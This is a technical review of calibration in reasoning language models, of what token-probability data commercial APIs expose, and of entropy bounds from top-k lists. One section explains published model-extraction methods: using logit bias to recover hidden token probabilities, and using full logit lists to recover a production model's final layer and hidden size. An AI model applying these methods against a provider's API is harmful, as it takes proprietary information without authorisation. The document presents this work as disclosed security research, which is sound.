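Ma, Wen and colleagues argue that a combined reward reduces accuracy. When a model is overconfident, the Brier term favours responses with lower confidence, and if those responses are less likely to be right, the same training step makes accuracy worse. Damani and colleagues prove that the best possible model faces no trade-off between accuracy and calibration, but their proof doesn't rule out a conflict between the two during training.

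The combined reward gave 0.9 points less accuracy than plain GRPO when both models had to state a confidence, and 3.9 points less than GRPO that was not asked for one. Separating the rewards seems to help, since DCPO without the separation had an accuracy of 57.3% and an ECE of 0.258.

DCPO's theory is weaker than its results, because its theorem assumes a proper scoring rule and the method's penalty, the absolute distance from the target, isn't one. If 70% of responses to a question are right and the model can't tell which, the targets are 0.85 for right responses and 0.35 for wrong ones. The model then minimizes its average penalty by stating 0.85 confidence, although its chance of being right is 0.7. Like the Brier reward, DCPO calibrates the stated confidence but not the answer token's probability.

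### Which probabilities are still useful after reasoning

If the answer token's probability is uninformative, other probabilities in the same transcript may be more useful. *On Calibration of Modern Language Models*, listed for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), compares ways to extract a model's confidence from its mathematical reasoning. Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026) give detailed results for what appears to be the same study in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*. They tested five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on GSM8K and SVAMP, two sets of school-level problems, and on the harder GSMHard.

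Single-pass methods reuse the probabilities from the original response, averaged over either the answer tokens or the whole text. Multi-pass methods run the model again. One is P(True), which asks the model whether its answer is correct. The other, Monte Carlo dropout, repeats the calculation with random parts of the network switched off and checks how much the answer token's distribution changes. It keeps the reasoning fixed and measures disagreement as

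$$H(\text{average distribution}) - \text{average } H(\text{each distribution})$$

A large value means that each run is confident but the runs favour different answers. The table gives the average ECE for the five models, calculated from the published results:

| Method | GSM8K | SVAMP | GSMHard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer tokens, mean probability | 0.158 | 0.135 | 0.494 |
| Whole response, mean probability | 0.094 | 0.068 | 0.418 |
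| Whole response, geometric mean | 0.095 | 0.078 | 0.371 |
| P(True) | 0.113 | 0.104 | 0.337 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.106 | 0.091 | 0.110 |
| *Average accuracy* | *82.9%* | *85.8%* | *48.8%* |

The answer tokens' probabilities were the worst calibrated on all three datasets. They still averaged about 0.98 on GSMHard, where the models got half the problems wrong. Averaging over the whole response lowered expected calibration error (ECE) in all 15 combinations of model and dataset. Ma, Schell and colleagues found that average token probability rises over the course of responses that end in a right answer and falls in those that end in a wrong one.

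The good results for whole responses may be partly coincidence. For Llama 3.1 8B, the mean probability had an ECE of only 0.053 on GSM8K, where the model was right 82% of the time. On GSMHard, the mean was at most 0.81 and the model was right only 35% of the time. A measure that stays near 0.8 will look calibrated on any test where the model scores about 80%.

Monte Carlo dropout was the only method that still performed well on GSMHard, but Ma, Schell and colleagues chose its dropout rate for each model and dataset using 100 problems with known answers. In those trials, raising the rate from 0.10 to 0.15 increased Llama 3.1 8B's ECE on GSM8K from 0.159 to 0.510. The method also needs about five runs and control over the network, which commercial APIs don't provide.

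P(True) is easier to use, and appending its question to the original conversation cut extra tokens by 88% with similar calibration. P(True) did little for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model trained to imitate a larger reasoning model, with an ECE of 0.634 on GSMHard. Some of that model's errors may come from its answer format, which didn't match the test's required format. But *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) also found poor calibration in a DeepSeek-R1 distilled model of about this size on multiple-choice science questions, with an ECE of 0.32 to 0.34 for self-checking and 0.38 for answer probabilities.

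A user who has some problems with known answers can also correct the probabilities afterwards. Isotonic regression, which fits a non-decreasing curve that maps raw confidence to accuracy, cut the answer-token ECE of Llama 3.1 8B on GSMHard from 0.622 to 0.064. Fifty examples were often enough for a large improvement. But the curve needs to be fitted to the same model and on problems of similar difficulty. A curve fitted to Llama on GSMHard raised its ECE on GSM8K by 0.19, and one fitted to Qwen3 4B on GSM8K raised Llama's ECE by 0.46.

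### How far the findings reach

These teams trained models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, mostly from the Qwen family. Both effects probably occur in larger models too, because the argument about the right-or-wrong reward doesn't depend on model size and copying a conclusion is no harder for a large model. How strong the effects are in larger models is unknown, because companies may add calibration rewards or other training that they don't describe.

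None of these studies measures answer-token calibration in a large closed reasoning model. Ma, Schell and colleagues list this as a limitation, since their methods require access to token probabilities and dropout. The closest evidence in the earlier sections is Scale's test of o1 and o3, which used the models' stated confidence. Outsiders can't easily measure answer-token calibration in these models because APIs often withhold logprobs for reasoning models.

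## What probability data do commercial APIs return?

When a commercial application programming interface (API) returns token probabilities, it usually lists no more than the 20 most likely tokens at each position. Several of the newest models return no probabilities, and OpenAI's GPT-6 models return them only with reasoning turned off, if at all. The values need careful interpretation because an API can rescale, round or replace them before the user sees them.

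### Limits by provider

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 as its most capable model. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), Astra doesn't support logprobs or custom values for temperature and top_p. The top_p setting limits sampling to the most likely tokens whose combined probability reaches a chosen threshold. OpenAI's general reference page, *Create a model response*, still describes fields for logprobs and a list of alternative tokens, so a developer who reads only that page could plan a test around data that Astra doesn't return.

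For the other GPT-6 models, the availability of logprobs depends on reasoning effort, the setting for how much a model reasons before it answers. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove temperature, top_p and logprobs from a request unless the effort is "none". GPT-6.1 Sol, like Astra, doesn't offer "none", so it can't return logprobs. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do offer it, which implies that they return logprobs when they answer without reasoning.

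An auditor who turns reasoning off to get the probabilities is testing a mode that many customers don't use. Terra, for example, defaults to "medium" effort, where its calibration could be quite different.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November 2026 and didn't mention logprobs in their changelog entry. The API reference has a sample reply from GPT-6.2 Astra with an empty logprobs field, but logprobs weren't turned on in the sample request.

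For the GPT-5 models, the best evidence on list length comes from users. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user found that GPT-5.1 returned at least five alternatives, while GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned a server error when the user requested more than one. Another user later succeeded in requesting 20 from GPT-5.4, but not from GPT-5.4 mini. This looks more like a fault than a policy, since the API returns a different message for forbidden requests. The tests also showed that if a user sets the list length without also asking for logprobs to be included, the request can succeed but return none.

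A user reports in *New Responses reasoning.content, reasoning.mode, prompt_cache_options not documented by rejecting models* that GPT-5.4 accepts a temperature when the request omits reasoning effort, but GPT-5.5 does not. This is probably because GPT-5.5 uses medium effort by default, as listed in the changelog.

Google added logprobs to Vertex AI, its cloud platform, in July 2025. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) gives a range of 1 to 20 alternatives and demonstrates the feature with Gemini 2.5 Flash. In August 2026, J_Kvt reported in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* that neither model returned logprobs on Vertex AI or Google AI Studio. According to a reply on the forum, this is intended, and 3.X models no longer return logprobs.

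Access can also depend on the interface. In *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, a user sent Gemini 2.0 Flash a request in OpenAI's format, and Google's server rejected "logprobs" as an unknown field.

Companies that host open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, set their own limits. In *Log Probabilities*, DeepInfra gives a range of 1 to 20 alternatives and uses DeepSeek-V3 as its example. The table is current as of late November 2026.

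| Service and models | Date of information | Longest list | Must reasoning be off? | Custom temperature? | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | September 2026 | No logprobs | It can't be turned off | No | Official |
| OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | September to October 2026 | Not stated | Yes | Only with reasoning off | Official |
| OpenAI: GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | November 2026 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Official |
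| OpenAI: GPT-5.4 | 2026 | 20 in one test, errors above 1 in another | Off in the test of 20 | Yes, with reasoning off | User reports |
| Google: Gemini 2.5 Flash on Vertex AI | July 2025 | 20 | Not stated | Not stated | Official |
| Google: Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.6 Flash | August 2026 | No logprobs | Not applicable | Not stated | User report and forum reply |
| DeepInfra: open-weight models | Undated | 20 | Not stated | Not stated | Official |

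Other companies' rules varied just as much in 2025. Anthropic's API did not offer logprobs, and xAI's API reference listed a maximum of eight alternatives. DeepSeek's API allowed up to 20 for its chat model but returned an error if a user requested logprobs from its reasoning model. These rules may have changed since.

Access to a model can also end. OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-5.1 on 1 April 2027, after which nobody outside the company will be able to repeat measurements made on it.

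### What a returned logprob stands for

The same model can produce different logprobs for the same token, depending on when the API calculates them. In the first section's example, the model gave Canberra a probability of 0.5. The table shows what an API might report:

| What the API reports | Probability of Canberra | Logprob |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own distribution | 0.500 | −0.693 |
| The distribution after a temperature of 0.5 | 0.727 | −0.318 |
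| The distribution after a top_p of 0.75 | 0.667 | −0.405 |
| The distribution after adding 1 to Canberra's logit | 0.731 | −0.313 |

A logprob of about −0.32 could mean that the model is confident or that the settings have sharpened its distribution. If the API accepts a custom temperature, a user can check whether it applies the temperature before reporting logprobs by sending the same prompt at temperatures of 1 and 0.5. If it does, the gap between the logprobs of Canberra and Sydney will double from 0.693 to 1.386. If the gap stays the same, the API reports the original distribution.

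When the temperature is known, multiplying the difference between two listed tokens' log probabilities by the temperature gives the log of their original probability ratio. This doesn't recover the original probabilities themselves, which also depend on the tokens missing from the list.

An API might also leave out special tokens, which control the conversation and never appear in the visible text, such as the token that marks the end of a reply. Suppose this end token has a probability of 0.2 and Canberra has 0.4. If the API drops the end token and rescales the rest, it will report 0.5 for Canberra, and the user won't see that the model might have stopped there. A user in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models* claims, without giving evidence, that OpenAI hides special tokens in this way by running a separate softmax.

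A similar question is whether an API calculates probabilities before or after it restricts the output. Dong asks Gemini to classify a restaurant review and allows only the answers "Positive", "Negative" and "Neutral". The logprobs are −0.0214 for "Neutral", −4.8219 for "Positive" and −5.6293 for "Negative", which correspond to probabilities of 0.979, 0.008 and 0.004 and add up to 0.990. The probabilities would add up to 1 if the API had rescaled them to cover only the permitted answers, so they seem to come from before the restriction.

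Dong also suggests accepting a classification automatically when its probability is above a threshold such as 90%, which is risky with an overconfident model.

Adding up the probabilities is a useful way to catch errors in any API reply, because the total can't exceed 1. A sample reply in DeepInfra's documentation fails this check. It gives logprobs of −0.0023, −1.42 and −3.87 for "Hello", "Hi" and "Hey", and the corresponding probabilities add up to 1.26. The writer probably made up the numbers to show the format.

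Rounding matters less. Another DeepInfra sample contains the logprobs −2.65625, −0.39575195, −3.15625 and −0.1385498. Apart from the last printed digits, a 16-bit floating-point format can store all four exactly, which suggests the software rounded them to that format. Between −2 and −4, the format's values are about 0.002 apart, so rounding a logprob in that range changes the probability by at most 0.1% of its value.

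*Class ChatCompletionTokenLogprob*, the documentation for OpenAI's Java software, says that the API returns a token's logprob only if the token is among the 20 most likely, and otherwise returns −9999. If that placeholder is treated as a real logprob, it gives a surprisal of about 14,400 bits, and one such value in a 100-token answer would raise the average by 144 bits per token. Analysis software should treat −9999 as missing data.

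In principle, the placeholder means that a token is outside the top 20. Its probability then can't be above 1/21, or about 4.8%, because at least 20 other tokens are as likely or likelier. This limit may not hold when the API is faulty. In March 2025, users reported in *Logprob Value of -9999 in API Responses* that two versions of GPT-4o were returning −9999 for ordinary tokens, including the brackets and colons in structured data, where a bracket is often almost certain at its position. The one example they posted also had an empty list of alternatives.

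Even a complete set of logprobs covers only the visible reply. OpenAI describes the option as returning values for the tokens in the message's content, which doesn't include hidden reasoning. Ma, Schell and colleagues found that averages over whole responses were better calibrated than answer-token probabilities, but users can't compute those averages for a model with hidden reasoning.

### How researchers recovered the full distribution

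In December 2023, OpenAI allowed up to five alternatives per token (*Using logprobs*, 2023), and Anyscale set the same limit for the open-weight models it hosted (*Output log probabilities*). OpenAI later raised its limit to 20.

Even with these limits, outsiders could work out the probability of any token, because OpenAI's API also accepted a logit bias, a number that the API adds to the logit of a chosen token. Developers can use it to discourage a word or rule it out. At the time, the API added the bias before it calculated the logprobs it returned.

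Finlayson, in *Obtaining logprobs from an LLM API*, showed how to reverse the effect. Adding a bias of $b$ to a token's logit multiplies the token's odds by $e^b$. If the API reports a probability of $p'$ with the bias, the original probability $p$ satisfies

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = e^{-b}\,\frac{p'}{1-p'}$$

Suppose a token has a probability of 0.001, too low to appear on the list. A bias of 6.91 multiplies its odds by 1,000, so it enters the list with a probability of about 0.50. That probability corresponds to odds of about 1 to 1, and dividing those odds by 1,000 recovers the original 0.001.

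The method can recover as many token probabilities per request as the list has places. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, recovering the full distribution at one position took 20,000 requests with a list of five, or 5,000 with a list of 20. Someone who needed only the 100 most likely tokens could lower the probabilities of those already known so that the next group appeared in the list, which took 20 requests with a list of five.

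OpenAI ended this by returning logprobs computed before the bias is applied. A bias can still change which token the model outputs, but not the reported probabilities.

The −9999 placeholder blocks a related method, in which a user adds a large bias to a rare token to force the model to write it, then reads the token's original logprob. The documentation describes the placeholder only as a sign that a token is very unlikely, so we can't tell whether OpenAI also meant it as a safeguard.

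### What full distributions reveal about a model's weights

Full distributions are sensitive because they can reveal part of the model itself. The list of internal numbers that the final layer turns into logits is much shorter than the vocabulary. In matrix form, the calculation is

$$z = W h$$

where $h$ holds the $d$ internal numbers, $W$ holds the weights of the final layer, and $z$ holds the logits for the whole vocabulary.

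Suppose a tiny model has four tokens and two internal numbers, $a$ and $b$, and its final layer produces the logits $a$, $b$, $2a + b$ and $a + 3b$. For every prompt, the third logit is twice the first plus the second, and the fourth is the first plus three times the second. An outsider who collects a few full lists of logits can infer from these patterns that the model has only two internal numbers. The same lists reveal the final layer's weights, except that the outsider can't tell which coordinates the model uses for its internal numbers. Within each list, logprobs differ from logits by a constant, which complicates the calculation but doesn't hide the patterns.

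For a model with 4,096 internal numbers, slightly more than 4,096 full lists are enough to find that size. Two teams showed in 2024 that this works on commercial models. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered the final layers of two older OpenAI models for less than $20. Ada had 1,024 internal numbers and Babbage had 2,048, sizes that OpenAI had not confirmed. In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta estimated the size of GPT-3.5 Turbo at about 4,096.

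Neither attack copied more than the final layer, which is a small part of a large network. But companies treat the size and design of their models as trade secrets, and the attacks needed only ordinary API access.

### Why companies restrict access

Model extraction is the best-documented reason for restricting probability data. Carlini and colleagues told the affected companies about their attack before publishing it, and report that OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response. The attack explains why APIs limit the use of logprobs with a logit bias. It is a weaker reason for withholding an ordinary top-20 list, which reveals only 20 of perhaps 100,000 values at a time, for tokens that vary from prompt to prompt.

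A company with a leading model may also withhold probabilities to make it harder for competitors to copy the model by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Probabilities make this training more efficient, because at each position the new model learns how likely 20 continuations are, not just which one the stronger model produced. However, neither OpenAI's pages on GPT-6 nor the reply on Google's forum gives distillation as the reason.

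OpenAI's restrictions on logprobs appear to be linked to reasoning. According to a user in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models*, no OpenAI reasoning model had returned logprobs since o1-preview, released in September 2024. Another user in the thread had relied on logprobs to judge answers drawn from retrieved documents, and had to stop after switching from GPT-4o to GPT-5 mini. When GPT-5.1 added an option to turn reasoning off in November 2025, users found that some logprobs had returned, although OpenAI hadn't announced the change. GPT-6 Astra then came without the option to turn reasoning off.

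OpenAI withdraws temperature and top_p under the same conditions as logprobs, which suggests a broader decision to fix how models sample while they reason, perhaps because other settings make the reasoning worse. Another possible motive is to stop competitors from copying the models' hidden reasoning, but fixing the temperature does little to prevent that. OpenAI may also see little use for the probability of a final answer that only repeats the conclusion of the model's reasoning.

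The rule about reasoning can't be the whole explanation, because gpt-5-chat-latest, a GPT-5 version that answers without reasoning, didn't return logprobs either. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a user found that the model accepted a custom temperature and a logit bias but rejected requests for logprobs. Withholding only the probabilities fits a concern about copying better than it fits a technical limit on reasoning models.

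## What does a top-k list prove about entropy?

A top-k list proves that the entropy lies within a range, which can be wide. The list determines the total probability of the hidden tokens but not how it is divided among them. In the example below, five listed tokens leave 20.3% of the probability hidden, and the entropy could be anywhere from 2.55 to 4.77 bits. The three estimates researchers usually compute from such a list are 1.10, 1.13 and 1.60 bits, all below the minimum possible entropy.

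The example comes from the documentation of *logprobe*, an open-source program that checks logprob data for errors. A model is about to write a greeting, and the API returns five candidates. The last column is each token's probability times its surprisal.

| Token | Logprob | Probability | Contribution to entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hello | −0.50 | 0.607 | 0.437 |
| Hi | −2.00 | 0.135 | 0.390 |
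| Hey | −3.50 | 0.030 | 0.152 |
| Greetings | −4.10 | 0.017 | 0.100 |
| Good | −4.80 | 0.008 | 0.056 |
| *Total* | | *0.797* | *1.135* |

Suppose the vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, as GPT-2's does. The tail mass is then $M = 0.203$, shared among $n = 50{,}252$ hidden tokens.

### What the list leaves open

An auditor knows that the hidden tokens' probabilities add up to $M$ and that none of them can be above the smallest listed probability, $p_k = 0.008$, because a more likely token would be on the list.

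Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access*, use the term "identified set" for all the distributions that fit a list. They point out that logprobs give the tail mass exactly, because the model has already divided by the total over the whole vocabulary. If the list gave raw logits for the same five tokens instead, the tail mass in this example could be anywhere from 0 to 0.998 by their formula.

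With logprobs, any two distributions in the set assign any event probabilities that differ by at most $M$. Their entropies can differ by far more than 0.203 bits, because a token with a tiny probability has a very high surprisal.

### The largest and smallest possible entropy

The listed tokens contribute 1.13 bits whatever the tail looks like. If $T$ is the contribution of the hidden tokens, the entropy is

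$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i \log_2 p_i + T$$

Each hidden token with probability $x$ adds $-x \log_2 x$ to $T$. This function is concave (its slope falls as $x$ grows), so moving a little probability from a likelier hidden token to a less likely one raises $T$, as long as the move doesn't reverse their order. Moving probability the other way lowers $T$. For example, two hidden tokens with probabilities 0.005 and 0.003 together add 0.0634 bits. They would add 0.0637 bits if both had probability 0.004, and 0.0557 bits if one had the whole 0.008.

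To find the largest possible entropy, keep evening out the hidden probabilities. Each step raises $T$ until all $n$ tokens have the same probability, $M/n$, which gives

$$T_{\max} = M \log_2 \frac{n}{M}$$

To find the smallest, pick two hidden tokens that are both above 0 and below $p_k$, and move probability from the smaller to the larger. This lowers $T$, and it can continue until one token reaches 0 or the other reaches $p_k$. When no such pair is left, as many hidden tokens as possible have probability $p_k$, one has the remainder, and the rest have none:

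$$T_{\min} = m\,p_k \log_2 \frac{1}{p_k} + r \log_2 \frac{1}{r}, \qquad m = \left\lfloor \frac{M}{p_k} \right\rfloor, \quad r = M - m\,p_k$$

The term with $r$ is zero if nothing remains.

In the greeting example, the even spread gives each hidden token a probability of about 0.000004. The tail then contributes 3.64 bits, for a total entropy of 4.77 bits. At the other extreme, 25 hidden tokens each have a probability of 0.008 and one has 0.003. The tail then contributes 1.42 bits, for a total of 2.55 bits.

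Both distributions fit the list, so nobody can tighten these bounds without more information. Every value between the bounds is also possible. If 100 hidden tokens shared the tail evenly, the entropy would be 2.95 bits. With 1,000 it would be 3.62 bits, and with 10,000 it would be 4.30 bits.

Every hidden token has a surprisal of at least $\log_2(1/p_k)$, so the tail contributes at least $M \log_2(1/p_k)$ bits to the entropy. Here this simpler lower bound is 1.414 bits, close to the exact minimum of 1.418.

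Both bounds are older than today's language models. Lam, Geng and Li (2014), in *Information-Theoretic Bounds for Performance of Resource-Constrained Communication Systems*, derived the same two arrangements of the tail while studying how to allocate resources such as time slots. *Arimoto-Rényi Conditional Entropy and Bayesian M-ary Hypothesis Testing* (2017) gives the minimum entropy of any distribution whose largest probability is known, and traces that result to earlier work by Kovalevsky, by Tebbe and Dwyer, and by Ho and Verdú. The result applies to the tail because dividing the hidden probabilities by $M$ turns them into a distribution with no probability above $p_k/M$.

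*Playing Games with Bounded Entropy* (Valizadeh and Gohari, 2017) explains that the minimum entropy under linear constraints lies at a corner of the permitted region, and that searching the corners is NP-hard in general, so no fast method is known. A top-k list is an easier case because every hidden token has the same upper limit on its probability. All the corners are therefore rearrangements of the same probabilities and have the same entropy.

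An auditor who knew only the length of the list and the tail mass could still use a classical result, Fano's inequality for list decoding. In the form that appears in *Concentration of Measure Inequalities in Information Theory, Communications and Coding (Second Edition)* (2012), it limits the entropy to

$$h(M) + (1-M)\log_2 k + M \log_2 V$$

where $V$ is the vocabulary size and $h(M)$ is the entropy of a two-way choice with probabilities $M$ and $1-M$. For the greeting, this gives 5.75 bits, so knowing the five listed probabilities lowers the upper bound by almost 1 bit.

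### How wide the range is

When $M$ is no larger than $p_k$, a single hidden token could have the whole tail, so $T_{\min} = M \log_2(1/M)$. The gap between the bounds is then

$$M \log_2 \frac{n}{M} - M \log_2 \frac{1}{M} = M \log_2 n$$

When $M$ is larger than $p_k$, the tail has to be spread over several tokens. This raises the minimum and makes the gap smaller than $M \log_2 n$. The table shows the gap in bits for a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, under three assumptions about $p_k$:

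| Tail mass | $p_k$ at least as large as $M$ | $p_k = 0.001$ | $p_k = 0.0001$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.0018 | 0.0018 | 0.0018 |
| 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| 0.1 | 1.76 | 1.10 | 0.76 |

The figure of 1.76 bits can occur only with a short list, because it requires every listed token to have a probability of at least 0.1. With a tail of 0.1, at most nine tokens can meet that requirement. For a list of 20, the widest possible gap at that tail mass is 1.62 bits, which occurs when all 20 tokens have a probability of 0.045.

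How precisely a top-k list determines entropy therefore depends mostly on the tail mass. A list that covers 99.99% of the probability determines the entropy to within 0.002 bits, while one that covers 90% can leave it uncertain by more than 1 bit.

Vocabulary size matters much less, which helps because companies don't always disclose it. Doubling the number of hidden tokens raises the upper bound by $M$ bits, or 0.2 bits for the greeting, and leaves the lower bound unchanged.

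Errors in the listed probabilities affect the entropy bounds because an auditor calculates the tail mass $M$ by subtracting those probabilities from 1. If rounding raises $M$ from its true value of 0.010 to 0.011, the largest possible tail contribution rises by 0.023 bits with a 200,000-token vocabulary.

A bigger danger is an API that rescales the listed probabilities to add up to 1. The tail would then seem empty, and the formulas would wrongly give 1.10 bits as the exact entropy for the greeting. The bounds also describe only the distribution that the API reports. If the API has already applied a temperature, they bound the entropy of the sharpened or flattened distribution.

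Sometimes the model writes a token that isn't on the list, and the API returns that token's logprob separately. The auditor can then move the token from the tail to the listed part, while keeping 0.008 as the limit for each token that is still hidden. This usually narrows the entropy range very little. If the model had written a sixth greeting with a probability of 0.005, the range would shrink from 2.55–4.77 bits to 2.55–4.73.

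### Three common estimates

Most researchers report a single number instead of a range. They usually compute it in one of three ways, and in the greeting example each of them falls short even of the lower bound:

| Estimate | Treatment of the tail | Result (bits) | Shortfall (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renormalised | Rescale the listed probabilities to add up to 1 | 1.10 | 1.46 to 3.68 |
| Truncated sum | Add up the listed contributions and ignore the rest | 1.13 | 1.42 to 3.64 |
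| One bucket | Treat the whole tail as one extra token | 1.60 | 0.95 to 3.17 |

In *EAGER*, Scalena, Zotos and colleagues (2026) use the renormalised estimate with the 20 most likely tokens. Their method starts a second line of reasoning whenever a model's entropy exceeds a threshold. They call the estimate a strong approximation to the full entropy and argue that the top 20 tokens usually have most of the probability, but they don't bound the error. Cheng and colleagues also rescaled the probabilities of the top 100 tokens in their study of base and tuned models.

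The documentation of *logprobe* correctly describes the renormalised estimate as a lower bound, provided the list contains the most likely tokens. Rescaling moves the probability of the unlisted tokens onto listed tokens that were already at least as likely, and by the concavity argument this can only lower the entropy.

Without this condition, the renormalised estimate can exceed the true entropy. If an API drops a special token with a probability of 0.9 and lists four others with 0.025 each, the estimate is 2 bits, but the true entropy is 0.67 bits.

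The truncated sum appears in *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (Moslonka, Garnier and colleagues, 2025). The sum underestimates the entropy unless the tail is empty, because it leaves out the hidden tokens' contributions, which can't be negative.

Kaltchenko (2025), in *Entropy Heat-Mapping*, estimates entropy by putting the whole tail in one bucket, and uses the estimate to find likely errors in GPT-4o's transcriptions of scanned mathematical pages. He proves that merging several tokens into one can't raise the entropy, so this estimate is also a lower bound. He adds that it equals the true entropy only when the tail is empty, but the two are also equal when one hidden token holds all of the tail's probability. That case is possible when $M$ is no larger than $p_k$, so the one-bucket estimate is then the sharp lower bound.

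The one-bucket estimate is also never more than $M \log_2 n$ bits too low. Kaltchenko requested lists of five or ten tokens and asked for a longer one the next time if the tail mass was above 0.1. With a vocabulary of 200,000 and a tail mass just under that limit, the estimate could still be up to 1.76 bits too low.

The bucket can hide much more entropy when a model has many equally good choices. In *Certain but not Probable?*, Toney-Wails and Wails (2025) tested whether GPT-4.1 and a DeepSeek model make random choices with the right probabilities. They requested the top 20 tokens and added an "other" token for the remaining probability. When they told GPT-4.1 to pick a book of the Bible, the average entropy estimate was 2.19 bits, compared with 6.04 bits for a uniform choice among 66 books.

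However, a model that chose uniformly could produce the same estimate. If each of the 66 titles began with a different token, the top 20 tokens would each have a probability of 1/66 and the tail would have 46/66. The one-bucket estimate would then be 2.19 bits. No tail token can have a probability above 1/66, so the tail must contain at least 46 tokens, which makes the sharp lower bound 6.04 bits, equal to the true entropy.

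GPT-4.1 was not choosing uniformly, since the average probability of its answers to this prompt was 0.4. Toney-Wails and Wails therefore drew the right conclusion for this prompt, but their entropy estimate couldn't have established it. They say their estimates are probably slightly too low, but for a model with many equally likely options, the shortfall could be several bits.

The three estimates don't always come in the same order. If 20 listed tokens each have a probability of 0.025, the truncated sum is 2.66 bits, the one-bucket estimate is 3.16 and the renormalised estimate is 4.32. The true entropy is at least 5.32 bits. An auditor who compares entropies from two studies should therefore check that both used the same estimate and the same list length.

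A single estimate can also rank positions in the wrong order. Suppose that at another position the model chooses among four equally likely tokens, with no tail, so the entropy is exactly 2 bits. All three estimates rank this position above the greeting, although the greeting's entropy is at least 2.55 bits.

*Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) defends a top-20 estimate by reporting a correlation of 0.999 with the exact entropy. This is good evidence that the estimate ranked most positions correctly for the model and text tested, which is often all a training method needs. It doesn't show that the estimated values are accurate, because an estimate that was always 60% of the true entropy would have a correlation of 1. Even with a very high correlation, the estimate can be far off at a few positions, and those may be the ones an auditor cares about.

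The "entropy bias" that *logprobe* reports is only the difference between the renormalised estimate and the truncated sum, although *logprobe* presents it as the exact error in a user's estimate. For the greeting, this difference is −0.04 bits, while the truncated sum is between 1.42 and 3.64 bits too low. Both estimates leave out the tail, so comparing them can't show how much entropy the tail contains.

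### A bound that assumes 50 possible tokens

Moslonka and colleagues do give an upper bound on the missing entropy. They ran their models with a setting that lets the software draw only from the 50 likeliest tokens, so with $K$ listed tokens there are at most $50 - K$ hidden ones that the model could still write. Spreading the tail evenly over those gives

$$M \log_2 \frac{50 - K}{M}$$

The formula is the same as $T_{\max}$ except for the number of hidden tokens. With their list of 15, that number is 35. One of their models has a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, so its full distribution has 131,057 hidden tokens. Since $\log_2 35$ is 5.1 and $\log_2 131{,}057$ is 17.0, the formula falls short of the full-vocabulary bound by 11.9 bits times the tail mass:

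| Tail mass | Bound with 35 hidden tokens (bits) | Bound with 131,057 hidden tokens (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.0018 | 0.0030 |
| 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| 0.1 | 0.85 | 2.03 |

The bound is reasonable for text produced with the 50-token cutoff, because the software can't choose a token outside the top 50. It doesn't limit the entropy of the model's full distribution. Moslonka and colleagues don't clearly separate these two cases when they describe their estimates as measuring the model's hesitation in its raw distribution. As they explain, software such as vLLM and OpenAI's API computes the returned logprobs from the raw logits. The tail mass they calculate therefore includes tokens below rank 50, which their formula treats as impossible.

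Using the formula on a commercial API that has no such cutoff could easily mislead an auditor. For the greeting, it would allow 45 hidden tokens and put the highest possible entropy at 2.72 bits instead of 4.77. When the tail mass is 0.0001, though, the formulas give almost the same maximum.

### From one token to a whole answer

The entropy of a whole answer follows from the chain rule, which Valizadeh and Gohari state for any sequence of random variables. For an answer with tokens $Y_1, \dots, Y_L$,

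$$H(Y_1, \dots, Y_L) = H(Y_1) + \sum_{t=2}^{L} H(Y_t \mid Y_1, \dots, Y_{t-1})$$

Each term in the sum is an average over all the ways the answer could have begun, weighted by their probabilities. If an auditor could see a top-k list after every possible beginning, the lower and upper bounds would add up to lower and upper bounds on the answer's entropy, and the gaps between them would add up too.

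The gaps add up quickly if every position has a noticeable tail. With a 200,000-token vocabulary and a gap of 0.18 bits at each position, the total gap for a 100-token answer is about 18 bits. A few positions often account for most of the total. In a 100-token answer from a 50,257-token vocabulary, one position like the greeting adds 2.2 bits, while the other 99, each with a tail mass of 0.0001, together add only 0.15 bits.

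An auditor who requests one answer sees only one path through the possibilities. Suppose a model begins its answer with "Yes" or "No", each with a probability of 0.5. After "Yes" it always writes the same thing, and after "No" it picks one of 16 equally likely explanations, each a single token. The entropy of the whole answer is

$$1 + 0.5 \times 0 + 0.5 \times 4 = 3 \text{ bits}$$

The token entropies along the path add up to 1 bit if the model writes "Yes" and 5 bits if it writes "No". The actual entropy is 3 bits, the average of the two sums, so a single path can understate or overstate it. Toney-Wails and Wails acknowledge that the correct calculation covers every possible output and that APIs return logprobs only along the one the model chose.

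A single path still gives a lower bound on the entropy of the whole answer, because every term in the chain rule is zero or more. To compute it, the auditor multiplies the lower bound at each position by the probability of the text before it and adds up the results. In the example, the total is 1 bit for the "Yes" path and $1 + 0.5 \times 4 = 3$ bits for the "No" path. The bound becomes weak for long answers, because the probability of the preceding text shrinks with every token.

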